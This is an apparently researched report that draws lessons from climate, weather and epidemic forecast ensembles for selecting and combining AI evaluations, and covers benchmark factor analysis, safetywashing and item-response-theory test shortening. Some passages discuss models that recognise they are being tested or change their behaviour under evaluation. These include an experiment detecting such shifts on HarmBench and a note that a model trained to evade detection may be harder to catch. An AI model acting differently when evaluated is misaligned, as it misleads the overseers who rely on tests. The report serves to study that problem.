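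The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) stopped treating all climate models' temperature projections as equally plausible. According to *Too Hot To Be True* (Lange, 2022), it drew on evidence from ancient climates, measurements of surface temperature and ocean heat, and models of physical processes. It combined this evidence with the climate models' results to publish "assessed" warming estimates. *Climate simulations* (Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues, 2022) urged other researchers to follow the IPCC's example. That is harder for studies of local extremes or rainfall because the assessed estimates cover only global warming, as Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* explains.

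Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) objected in a reply, *Climate impact assessments should not discount `hot' models*. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) argues that the high simulations are still valuable for studying "what if" cases.

Much of this disagreement seems to be about purpose. Someone estimating the most likely warming should give little weight to models that conflict with other evidence, but an engineer checking whether a sea wall would survive a bad outcome may want to keep them, provided that nobody presents the result as likely. Similarly, if one AI evaluation gives much more alarming results than the rest, evaluators might reasonably leave it out of an average and still investigate what it found.

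### Choosing a small set of climate models

Many studies of local climate can use only a few simulations. Merrifield and colleagues built a tool that selects a set of simulations by balancing three aims: accurate simulation of the past climate (performance), separate origins (independence) and a wide range of projected futures (spread). They demonstrated it with sets of three to five models for Europe. The user decides how much each aim matters, and different priorities produce different sets. The table adds the nearest equivalent choice for someone selecting AI evaluations.

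| Aim | What the climate user must decide | Risk if this aim comes first | Equivalent choice for AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Which observations, region and season to check | The chosen models may be close relatives | Which known outcomes a test should have predicted |
| Independence | How similar two models must be to count as one family | It may be hard to pick the best model from each family | Whether shared authors, tasks or graders make tests relatives |
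| Spread | Which future changes to cover, and how widely | The extreme models may be unrealistic | Which capabilities and threat routes to cover |

Merrifield and colleagues also review earlier attempts to choose subsets. Evans and colleagues found in 2013 that models' independence matters more than their performance when a small set needs to reflect the range of a large one. Herger and colleagues found in 2018 that choosing models by performance ranking sometimes reproduced the large ensemble's average less well than choosing them at random.

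These results show how well the small set matches the large ensemble, not how well it predicts the future climate. If the large ensemble is wrong, a small set that reproduces it is equally wrong. The same would be true of a few AI benchmarks chosen because they predict the average score on a hundred others.

### How far the comparison with AI evaluations holds

The TIGGE results support choosing a few good members when a long record shows which members are good. Thousands of comparisons between forecasts and observed weather showed ECMWF's lead. Like the studies of selected crowds, these results only indirectly support curators who choose AI evaluations by inspecting the tasks.

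Reforecasts may be the most useful idea to borrow. Evaluators could run a new test on older AI models that are still available and use the results to correct the test's forecasts. But few older models have been through a controlled trial, so evaluators would have far fewer than the 90 past cases that Hagedorn and colleagues had for each correction.

Forecasts based on AI evaluations can also be overconfident. A benchmark with a thousand questions may have a margin of error of only three percentage points, but that margin usually accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the questions measure the wrong thing. A forecast based on that margin would have too little spread, like an overconfident weather ensemble. Adding other tests of the same capability could help for the reason Weigel gives, as long as their flaws differ and evaluators can express the results as forecasts of the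 same outcome.

Assessing dangerous capabilities resembles climate projection more than weather forecasting, because the systems of most concern will differ from those that supplied the past data. A test may rank weak models correctly but fail for stronger ones, which may solve every task or recognise that they are being tested. Even in weather forecasting, machine-learned systems have raised doubts about established checks. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, write that researchers are only beginning to understand where these systems' forecasts are useful, and that it is unclear how much the usual checks need to change.

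AI evaluators can run a controlled trial within months, while climate scientists can't check a projection for 2100 until then. But AI evaluators also face a difficulty that weather and climate forecasters don't, because dropping an evaluation may leave a threat route untested. Every system in the TIGGE comparison forecast the same temperatures, so dropping five systems still left a forecast for every temperature. The weather results are therefore relevant to how many tests to use for a single capability, but they give no reason to test fewer capabilities.

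## What epidemic forecasting found about selecting models

Epidemic forecasters have compared small and large groups of models more systematically than the TIGGE study of weather models did. Researchers took collections of models built by separate teams, formed every possible smaller group, and scored each group against the cases, hospital admissions or deaths that followed. All the models in a group forecast the same quantity, so these results again concern how many tests to use for a single capability.

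### How a forecast hub works

A forecast hub collects forecasts from many teams in a common format and combines them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched one for COVID-19 in April 2020. A European hub for 32 countries followed in March 2021. Every week, teams submitted forecasts of cases and deaths for the next one to four weeks.

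A team could submit up to 23 quantiles rather than a single best guess. If a team's 90% quantile for deaths in Ohio was 500, the team saw a 90% chance of 500 deaths or fewer. The hub combined the submissions one quantile at a time, so its own 90% quantile was the mean or median of all the teams' 90% quantiles. Researchers later scored the forecasts against the reported counts using the weighted interval score (WIS), for which lower is better. They also scored a simple baseline that projected the latest count forward, with uncertainty based on past weekly changes.

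Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, evaluated 79 weeks of US death forecasts. The forecast hub's ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline, a relative score of 0.61. The best individual model scored 0.63, and nine models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble's main advantage was consistency. It gave the best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one that ranked in the top half more than three quarters of the time. An agency choosing one model in April 2020 couldn't have known which would do best, and might have chosen the one that scored 3.17.

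An ensemble can still be less accurate than a very simple forecast. The review *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* describes an instance in which the historical average of West Nile virus cases in the US beat most of the models and their ensemble.

### Protection from broken forecasts

Teams sometimes submitted wildly wrong forecasts because of software errors, bad assumptions or odd data. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Ohio in February 2021. The latest data contained a large spike in deaths that officials later reassigned to earlier weeks, and two teams' forecasts from the same day differed by orders of magnitude.

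A single extreme forecast can distort the mean. If five teams forecast 100, 110, 120, 130 and 10,000 deaths, the mean is 2,092 and the median is 120. The US hub switched from the mean to the median in July 2020, and the European hub did so a year later.

*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) compared mean and median ensembles on a year of forecasts. Scores were relative to a baseline that repeated the latest count, and lower was better. For deaths one week ahead, the median scored 0.61 and the mean scored 1.81, much worse than the baseline. Giving more weight to models with better scores improved the mean to 0.65 but left the median at 0.61. For cases one week ahead, the mean did slightly better, scoring 0.61 to the median's 0.64.

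A faulty AI evaluation could distort an average in the same way, for instance if a grading error gave every model a score of zero. If evaluators can put the results on a common scale, they can guard against this by taking the median, even when nobody has found the fault. But a median also hides the result of a lone test that is right. In July 2021, only one model in the US hub predicted the rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave. Ray and colleagues warn that removing extreme forecasts before combining the rest carries the same risk, because occasionally only one or two models have predicted exponential growth.

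### How many models are enough

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, tested different-sized groups of models on five collections of US forecasts, covering COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths, influenza admissions, and levels of influenza-like illness. For the first four collections they formed every possible group, including 2,047 from the eleven models of COVID-19 admissions. The 23 models of influenza-like illness could form more than eight million groups, so they tested at most 1,000 of each size.

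Every group of more than three models beat the baseline. Larger groups were only slightly more accurate on average, but their accuracy varied much less. For influenza admissions, going from four models to seven improved the average score by 2%, while the interquartile range of the scores (the spread of the middle half) shrank by 56.5%. Some of this shrinkage is automatic, because any two groups of seven drawn from a pool of eight share six models. Even so, someone who can't tell good models from bad ones gains more from extra models than the 2% average improvement, because a larger group is less likely to score much worse than average.

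Becker, Sherratt and colleagues found much the same in Europe in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*. They used forecasts for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France on 52 weekly dates from March 2021 to March 2022. They kept the models that had submitted forecasts for at least half of that period, and formed every group whose members had all submitted together for at least half of it. They compared the score of each group's median forecast with that of an ensemble of all the available models.

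In most cases, accuracy improved most as groups grew from two to four models, then levelled off or improved slowly. For deaths in Poland, however, moderate gains continued in larger groups. With few exceptions, groups of four or more beat the baseline. Scores also varied less as groups grew. This happened even at small sizes, where some groups shared no models, so overlap between groups can't be the whole explanation.

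### Picking the recent best

Some small groups did better than the full ensemble, but this is useful only if forecasters can identify those groups in advance. Becker and colleagues therefore selected models using only the outcomes an organiser would have known at the time. At each date, they ranked the models by their scores over the previous four weeks and kept the best 3, 5, 8 or 10. They combined these by mean or median, with and without extra weight for the most accurate.

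None of these methods consistently beat the unweighted median of all the models. Averaged over the five countries, most scores were close to the full ensemble's. Selection did worse than the full ensemble more often for deaths than for cases. The clearest gain was for cases in Poland with a weighted median, but the researchers found nothing distinctive about the models chosen there and think the gain may be due to chance. They advise organisers to gather about four to six models and take the unweighted median.

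Kennedy and colleagues compared the COVID-19 ensembles that forecasters used during winter in England with smaller ensembles assembled retrospectively from the same models. The ensembles used at the time were on average 43% worse at predicting admissions than the smaller ones, but still 2% better than the individual models. To do better, an organiser would have needed a way to identify the better combinations during the winter.

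Becker and colleagues note that their pool contained neither near-identical models nor clearly poor ones, so they cannot rule out that near-copies would do harm, or that selection would help if some models were consistently poor. The pool was also small. The study sometimes chose the best five models from fifteen, but sometimes from only six, which removes just one. It therefore supports keeping all of a moderate number of competent models, but provides little evidence about pools in which some models are broken.

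### Choosing groups that have worked well together

Fox and colleagues had more success with a different method. They divided each collection of forecasts into an earlier training period and a later test period. They used the training period either to rank the models by individual accuracy and take the top few, or to score every possible group of models and take the best one. The table, from the appendix to *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, compares both approaches with random groups of the same size in the test period.

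| Forecast | Models in the pool | Top individuals match or beat a random group | Best past group matches or beats a random group | Average improvement from choosing the best past group over the top individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 7 | 33% | 71% | 11.9% |
| COVID-19 admissions | 11 | 87% | 89% | 1.5% |
| COVID-19 deaths | 10 | 64% | 83% | 1.3% |
| Influenza admissions | 8 | 72% | 97% | 8.1% |
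| Influenza-like illness | 23 | 62% | 99.7% | 8.1% |

For COVID-19 cases, ensembles of the models with the best individual scores did worse than ensembles of models picked at random. This is probably because the best individual models can make the same mistakes, and an ensemble scores well only if its members' errors partly cancel. Fox and colleagues recommend choosing models by how well they have performed together as an ensemble.

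This contradicts Becker's result less than it seems to, because the two studies made different comparisons. Fox and colleagues mostly compared their chosen groups with random groups of the same size, while Becker and colleagues compared theirs with the whole pool. In Fox's study, the group of four with the best past performance did about as well as the US hub's published ensemble, which generally had more members. Adding more models to the chosen group often made it worse.

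Choosing a group of models takes far more data than ranking models individually. Fox and colleagues had months or years of outcomes in many places to compare the 330 groups of four that eleven models can form. Fifty AI evaluations can form about 2.1 million groups of five, and with only a few known outcomes, many of those groups would have a perfect record by luck.

### When past accuracy is a good guide

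Weighting, like selection, depends on good models staying good. Ray and colleagues tested this in the US hub by choosing the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and giving model m the weight

wₘ = e^(−θ·Sₘ)/Σ e^(−θ·Sⱼ)

where Sₘ is the model's recent score relative to the baseline and the sum covers all ten models. The number θ controls how strongly the weights favour accurate models. If it is zero, all the weights are equal. For three models with scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, θ = 1 gives weights of 40%, 33% and 27%, while θ = 5 gives 67%, 24% and 9%. Each week the researchers chose the θ that would have worked best over the training window.

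The researchers developed the method on forecasts up to April 2021, and in that period the trained ensembles did better than the untrained ones for both cases and deaths. They then stopped changing the method and scored it on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The trained ensembles still did better for deaths, but they did worse for cases.

Ray and colleagues think the difference arose because deaths follow cases. A model can use a rise in reported cases to predict a later rise in deaths, and a few models did this well for long periods. Cases have no equally good early indicator, so the models with the best recent record were often those that simply extended the current trend, which worked until the trend changed.

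In two cases, the trained ensemble gave a model more weight just as its accuracy fell. The model that predicted the Delta wave had the best score in July 2021, so the ensemble began to give it more weight. But it kept predicting growth as the wave subsided, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. Another model predicted the start of the Omicron wave and then overshot near the peak. In a later analysis, limiting any one model to 20–30% of the weight reduced the damage considerably, and the US hub adopted a limit of 30% in January 2022.

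Training also failed in Europe, for deaths as well as cases. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best models overall left some countries with forecasts from only a few of the ten. A similar problem would arise if the AI evaluations with the best overall record mostly covered cyberattacks and included only one or two biology tests.

### Three influenza seasons with different winners

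Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, applied the same weighting formula to forecasts of US influenza admissions. They trained ensembles on the previous two, four or six weeks, combined the forecasts by mean or median, and allowed no model more than 30% of the weight. The table gives each trained ensemble's WIS relative to the untrained median of all models, so a figure below 1 means training helped.

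| Trained ensemble | National, 2022–23 | National, 2023–24 | National, 2024–25 | States and territories, 2022–23 | States and territories, 2023–24 | States and territories, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
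| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

In every column, at least one of the six trained ensembles beat the untrained median, but this is weak evidence for training. If each had an independent 50% chance of beating the median, at least one would do so in a given column 98% of the time. The six are related, so the true figure is lower, but the best of six still has an unfair advantage over a single competitor.

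The best method also changed between seasons. In the national forecasts, the two-week mean was best in 2024–25, at 0.80, but had more than twice the untrained median's error in 2022–23. Using each season's best method for the following season would have scored 1.11 and then 1.08 nationally, both worse than the untrained median. For the states and territories, the same approach would have scored 0.97 and then 1.04.

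The state and territory results are more encouraging. Both ensembles trained on two weeks of data beat the untrained median in all three seasons, by 2% to 13%. Forecasts for more than fifty places give more information about a model than forecasts of one national total. But influenza rises and falls in many states at once, so three seasons still provide only a few independent tests.

Frutos and colleagues suggest short training windows for seasons with rapid changes, such as 2024–25, and long windows for stable ones. They could not carry weights over from one season to the next because the participating models changed each year, so every season began with several weeks of collecting new scores. For now, they lean towards the untrained median.

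It may be possible to learn which models work best in which conditions. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* describes an ensemble that adapts to how fast a disease is spreading, using each model's past rank in similar conditions. This ensemble beat traditional ones on simulated outbreaks. However, the simulations covered only new diseases in populations without immunity, and researchers can simulate as many past outbreaks as they want for ranking the models.

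### A small set chosen by inspection

Australia's COVID-19 forecasters chose models largely by examining them, as curators usually choose AI evaluations. Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026) describe an ensemble of only two to four models in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*. A group of researchers under contract to the government built the ensemble. Each week they reviewed every model's output, decided together which models to include, and gave each team equal weight. They excluded models that had technical faults, showed large systematic errors in recent weeks or gave implausible results, but did not choose models by ranking their scores.

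Between July 2020 and December 2022, the ensemble was the best or second-best forecast 67% of the time and in the top three 99% of the time. There were usually only four competitors, including the ensemble, so a forecast ranked at random would be in the top two 50% of the time and in the top three 75%. An ensemble also tends to avoid last place, since its forecasts lie between those of its members.

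Knowing the models well helped the group respond to a new variant, Omicron BA.5, in June 2022. The group received genetic data from New South Wales on how fast the variant was spreading and added them to the models that simulated transmission. The next forecasts predicted a rise in cases even though reported cases were falling, and cases began to rise later that month. A hub that only receives finished forecasts could not have made this change itself.

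But careful review didn't prevent shared errors. When the first Omicron wave arrived, all the models underestimated how quickly cases would surge and then decline. Their forecasts were too low at first, then too high, and put the peaks about two weeks late. Moss and colleagues attribute this partly to assumptions about vaccine protection, testing and school holidays. They did not compare the reviewed set with an unreviewed one, so their results do not show how much the review improved accuracy.

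### Do correlated errors explain the small gains?

Dudley and Eisenberg think epidemic ensembles have performed below their potential. They point out that the US COVID-19 ensemble was only 1% more accurate than its best member, and that the CDC's influenza ensemble ranked second in 2021 and fifth of 17 in 2022. They blame correlated errors, which they say arise because teams use similar methods and the same data. When they sorted models of COVID-19 cases into four clusters, the average correlation within a cluster was 0.91.

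The 1% figure understates the ensemble's usefulness because it compares the ensemble with its best member, which nobody could have identified beforehand. By average absolute error relative to the baseline, the ensemble scored 0.66, its best member 0.67 and the median model 0.87. The ensemble therefore had 24% less error than the median model, which is a fairer measure of what an agency gained by using it.

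Dudley and Eisenberg also overstate how much averaging would reduce error if the models' errors were independent. They imagine 28 models that each score 0.95 and divide by 28, which gives 0.03. But averaging 28 independent errors divides their variance by 28, so the typical size of the error falls only by a factor of √28, or about 5.3. The result should be 0.95/5.3, or about 0.18.

Their main argument survives this correction. If 28 equally good models each score 0.87 and their errors have a correlation of r, the average should score about

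0.87 × √(1/28 + (27/28)r)

Dudley and Eisenberg found an average correlation of 0.60. With r = 0.60, the formula gives 0.68, close to the actual 0.66. The comparison is only approximate because they measured the correlation on forecasts of cases, while the scores are for deaths. The formula also assumes unbiased models and a simple average.

Correlated errors would also explain why Fox and Becker found that accuracy levels off so early. If the correlation between models' errors is r = 0.60, going from one model to four reduces the typical error by 16%, and going from four to 28 reduces it by only another 6%. If the errors were independent, the second step would reduce it by 62%.

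Becker and colleagues found no clear relationship between accuracy and either of two kinds of diversity. They compared groups containing a single type of model, such as statistical models or simulations of transmission, with groups that mixed types. They also measured how far apart the members' forecasts were. These results don't support Dudley and Eisenberg's recommendation that organisers choose models for their diversity.

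This need not conflict with the ambiguity decomposition, in which more disagreement means less error only if the members' average error stays the same. If one group has an average squared error of 100 and a spread of 40, its mean has a squared error of 60. A more varied group with an average squared error of 130 and a spread of 70 also gets 60. The decomposition also applies to means and squared errors, while Becker and colleagues used medians and the WIS.

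Model type may also be a poor guide to independence. A statistical model and a simulation can both rely on the same case reports and fail together when reporting changes, much as the two ECMWF weather systems resembled each other despite their different methods. Becker and colleagues suggest comparing the pattern of models' errors over time, which would test Dudley and Eisenberg's idea more directly. They also had few single-type groups to study, so they could have missed a modest benefit from mixing types.

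Some of the correlation is beyond any organiser's control. If a state adds a backlog of old cases to this week's count, every forecast for that week will be too low, however different the models are. Correlated errors probably explain much of why large ensembles gain so little, but it is unclear how much of the correlation a more varied pool would remove. For AI evaluations, mixing formats, such as quizzes and practical tasks, would be the equivalent of mixing model types. Becker's result is a reason to check whether tests of different formats fail on different AI systems.

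### How far the comparison with AI evaluations holds

The hub results suggest that about four to six competent tests of one capability could do nearly as well as a much larger number. This is an argument against building a twentieth test of the same skill when other threat routes have none, but it holds only if the tests are competent. A broad ensemble of AI evaluations may include near-copies and tests with serious faults, and Becker's pool had neither. The finding that selection gave no consistent advantage is therefore not evidence that evaluators can skip vetting.

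Hubs can also correct their methods quickly because outcomes arrive every week. In Cramer's study, each model could make up to 17,006 checkable forecasts, counting every combination of week, place and forecast length. Even with that much data, forecasters struggled to find weights that kept working. This strengthens the case for equal weights when evaluators have only a few completed trials.

A forecasting hub can take the median of its teams' forecasts because every team forecasts the same count. Evaluators could take the median of several tests of one capability, but they would need to consider each capability separately so that a low score on software attacks doesn't hide a high one on virology.

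Forecast hubs were least reliable when an epidemic changed direction. Cramer and colleagues found that models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. The first appearance of a dangerous capability in an AI model would be a change of this kind, so an ensemble's good average record might be weak evidence that it would give warning.

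Cramer and colleagues point out that scoring forecasts only at turning points can reward a model that constantly predicts extreme change. Likewise, a set of evaluations that called every AI model dangerous would be right about every model that turned out to be dangerous, so it would be a mistake to judge evaluations on those models alone.

Early indicators may offer a better way to anticipate such changes. Training worked for forecasts of US deaths partly because changes in reported cases came before changes in deaths, and precursor capabilities could provide similar warning for AI. But epidemiologists had enough data on cases and deaths to estimate the delay between them, and evaluators have no comparable record for precursors.

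## How much different AI evaluations overlap

A large collection of AI benchmarks may measure many separate abilities or mostly one. If fifty benchmarks rank AI models in nearly the same order, evaluators could run five of them and learn almost as much. But the small differences between rankings might reveal a dangerous capability, for example in a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at virology.

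### How factor analysis works

Psychologists developed factor analysis to study why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. It looks for a few hidden abilities that could produce the observed correlations between tests. With a single hidden ability g, a model's score on benchmark i, in standard deviations from the average, is

xᵢ = λᵢg + uᵢ

The loading λᵢ is how strongly benchmark i depends on g, and uᵢ covers everything specific to that benchmark, including chance. If the uᵢ terms are uncorrelated with one another and with g, the correlation between benchmarks i and j is λᵢλⱼ.

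Suppose that, across many models, scores on coding and maths tests correlate at 0.72, coding and biology at 0.63, and maths and biology at 0.56. A single common factor, g, reproduces all three correlations if its loadings are 0.9 for coding, 0.8 for maths and 0.7 for biology. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that comes from g, which is 81% for coding, 64% for maths and 49% for biology. The remaining 51% of the variance in biology could reflect skill specific to biology or noise, and these correlations can't show which.

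A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of all the scores that captures the most variance. It doesn't separate shared variance from variance specific to each benchmark, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those from factor analysis.

### Evidence for a general capability factor

Ryan Kearns's master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), reviews the early studies. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors behind language models' results and an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 in a much larger collection of models and proposed a single general factor.

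Evaluations of current models overlap at least as much. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed scores published in July 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers under the same conditions. The main sample was 96 model configurations (each a model run at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance.

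*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result, with one factor accounting for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. However, its data also came from Artificial Analysis, so this is not an independent replication. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found a single factor in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. But the correlation between HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, was only 0.04. Some correlations in that study are based on as few as five models, so this low figure may be due to chance.

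The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Zhu notes that Maimon and colleagues, who used a more permissive rule than Zhu's, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, relies on benchmarks having a lot in common. According to Zhu, the work behind it combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, but it assumes from the start that capability has a single dimension, so a model with one unusual skill would still get a single number.

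The correlations in these studies are between scores, not errors, so they can't be put into the formula for the effective number of evaluations.

### The effect of release dates

Evaluations overlap partly because newer models are better at most things. Suppose two abilities are unrelated among models released in the same month, but both improve steadily over the years. If release date accounts for three quarters of the variance in each score, the two scores will correlate at 0.75.

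In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variance in the leading factor. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the leading factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5 to 33 percentage points. With only one entry for each underlying model, the drop was 24 points. Kearns found a similar pattern for model size on another leaderboard, where adjusting for size reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

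A general capability score therefore probably predicts when an ability will become common better than it predicts which current models have it. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs to know whether that model has the ability.

### How a dominant factor can hide a separate skill

A general factor can account for most of the variance in a set of benchmarks even if one of them is unrelated to the rest. Suppose eleven benchmarks all correlate at 0.85 with one another, and a twelfth, a test of virology skill, correlates with none of them. The first principal component still accounts for 79% of the total variance, about the same as in Zhu's data. All the correlations in Zhu's data were positive, so no benchmark was this isolated, but the percentage alone wouldn't have shown that.

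The usual methods for counting factors would miss the virology test too. Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than random data of the same size usually would. A second factor had to account for more than 1.57 times the variance of a single benchmark, so an isolated benchmark can't form a factor by itself, however accurately it measures a real skill. A curator who kept only the benchmarks with the highest loadings would drop such a benchmark first.

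### Overlap among safety benchmarks

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks, which captured 70.8% of the variance. They then correlated this score with each safety benchmark.

Two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences correlated with capability at 0.79 and 0.62. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so these alignment benchmarks were about as closely related to capability as capability benchmarks were to each other. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a general improvement in capability as an advance in safety. Scores for weaponisation risk, where a high score meant less dangerous knowledge, correlated negatively with capability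 because more capable models tended to have more of this knowledge. General benchmarks may therefore give some early indication of dangerous knowledge, though the models in this study are now old.

Benchmarks of how models respond to harmful requests seem to overlap less. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks and ran a factor analysis on 134 of the models. A single factor accounted for only 47% of the variance in the models' estimated abilities. Three factors, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, accounted for 77%.

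Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which are both higher for models that refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both sets of scores correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which are higher for models that answer harmless requests that look harmful. Averaging scores from such benchmarks can be misleading. A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would average 67% across the three, with 100% on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard.

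These results concern what models are willing to do more than what they are able to do. None of the factor analyses described here covers a dedicated set of dangerous-capability tests, so it is unknown whether scores on such tests reflect one factor or several.

### Item response theory

Factor analysis usually works with whole benchmarks. Item response theory (IRT) works with the single questions or tasks, called items, and estimates how hard each one is and how well it separates weak models from strong ones. In a common version, a model of ability θ solves an item with probability

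P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability at which a model has an even chance of solving the item. The discrimination a is how sharply the chance rises around that point. An item's information, which measures how much a response helps to pin down the model's ability, is

information = a²P(1 − P)

The standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. The table compares three items with a = 2, taken by a weaker model (ability 0) and a stronger one (ability 3).

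| Item | Difficulty | Weaker model's chance | Information about weaker model | Stronger model's chance | Information about stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 98% | 0.07 | Over 99.9% | 0.0002 |
| Medium | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 99.8% | 0.01 |
| Hard | 3 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 50% | 1.00 |

The medium item provides almost all the information about the weaker model, and the hard item provides almost all the information about the stronger one. An adaptive test therefore updates its estimate of a model's ability after each response and selects the most informative remaining item, while a fixed short test gives every model the same items.

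A percentage score treats all items as equally informative. Jo and Wilson (2026) explain in *Position* that under item response theory (IRT), two models with the same percentage can have different abilities if they fail different items. They also caution that the theory was developed for people and treats mistakes as random once ability is known. But AI models often make systematic mistakes, for instance when the wording or format of a question changes.

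### Recovering a full score from a few items

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that two earlier methods, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, reduced capability leaderboards to 1–3% of their items. The team achieved similar reductions for safety benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested six benchmarks, including the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to bioweapons. Both teams chose items using one group of models and checked the results on others. The table shows either the typical (root-mean-square) error in estimating the full score, on a scale from 0 to 1, or the correlation between the models' rankings on the subset and on the full benchmark.

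| Study | Target | Items in full | Items in subset | Measure | Selected items | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Refusal strictness | 2,728 | 25 | Error | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Truthfulness | 1,619 | 25 | Error | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Contextual harm | 720 | 25 | Error | 0.065 | 0.067 |
| Spagliardi and colleagues | AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | Rank correlation | 0.91 | 0.73 |
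| Spagliardi and colleagues | HarmBench | 400 | 17 | Rank correlation | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Spagliardi and colleagues | WMDP biology | 1,273 | 78 | Rank correlation | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Spagliardi and colleagues | SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | Rank correlation | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Small subsets of benchmark items came close to the full results, probably because the benchmarks contain a lot of repetition. Choosing the items carefully was often little better than choosing them at random. In Fonseca Rivera's study, score estimates from about ten adaptively chosen items had 18–34% less error than estimates from ten random items on three benchmarks. With fifty items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Careful selection did worst on SafetyBench, perhaps because Spagliardi's team had only 19 models to use in learning which items were informative.

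Shortening a test makes it harder to spot response patterns that are improbable for a model's estimated ability, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models in a prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then looked for such patterns in 196 HarmBench items. With the false alarm rate set at 10%, they flagged 90% of runs in which a model changed its behaviour only on its weakest category of harm, but just 35% of runs in which it changed on every item. Combining this check with the model's past ability estimates raised detection to 94–97%. Ten items would probably be too few for an odd pattern to stand out. The models in this study were following an instruction, and a model trained to evade detection might be harder to catch.

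### Why a matching average can miss a rare skill

Both IRT studies judged a subset by how well it reproduced the overall result, and a rare skill hardly affects that result. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 10 require a dangerous skill. Two models each solve 60% of the other 990, but one solves all 10 dangerous items and the other solves none. Their scores on the full benchmark are 60.4% and 59.4%. The table's errors of 4 to 7 percentage points are far larger than this difference. A random subset of 25 items has a 78% chance of containing none of the dangerous ones, and even a subset of 100 has a 35% chance.

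A high rank correlation leaves similar room for error. If a subset puts the most capable of ten models in fourth place and orders the other nine correctly, the correlation is still 0.93.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found direct evidence that models with similar abilities can behave differently. In 41 of the 8,911 pairs of models, a 40-item test could not distinguish the two models on any of the eight benchmarks. Yet the models in these pairs received different scores on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Some of these differences are noise, since a model doesn't always repeat its answers.

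Both teams also discarded items on which the models' scores didn't vary, because such items can't help to rank them. But an item that every current model fails may be the first to reveal a new ability. Its difficulty can't be estimated, because the results show only that it is too hard for every model tested. An adaptive test would therefore have no basis for choosing it, even for a much stronger model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their short tests may not remain informative for future models, and Spagliardi and colleagues note that their item estimates apply only to the models they tested.

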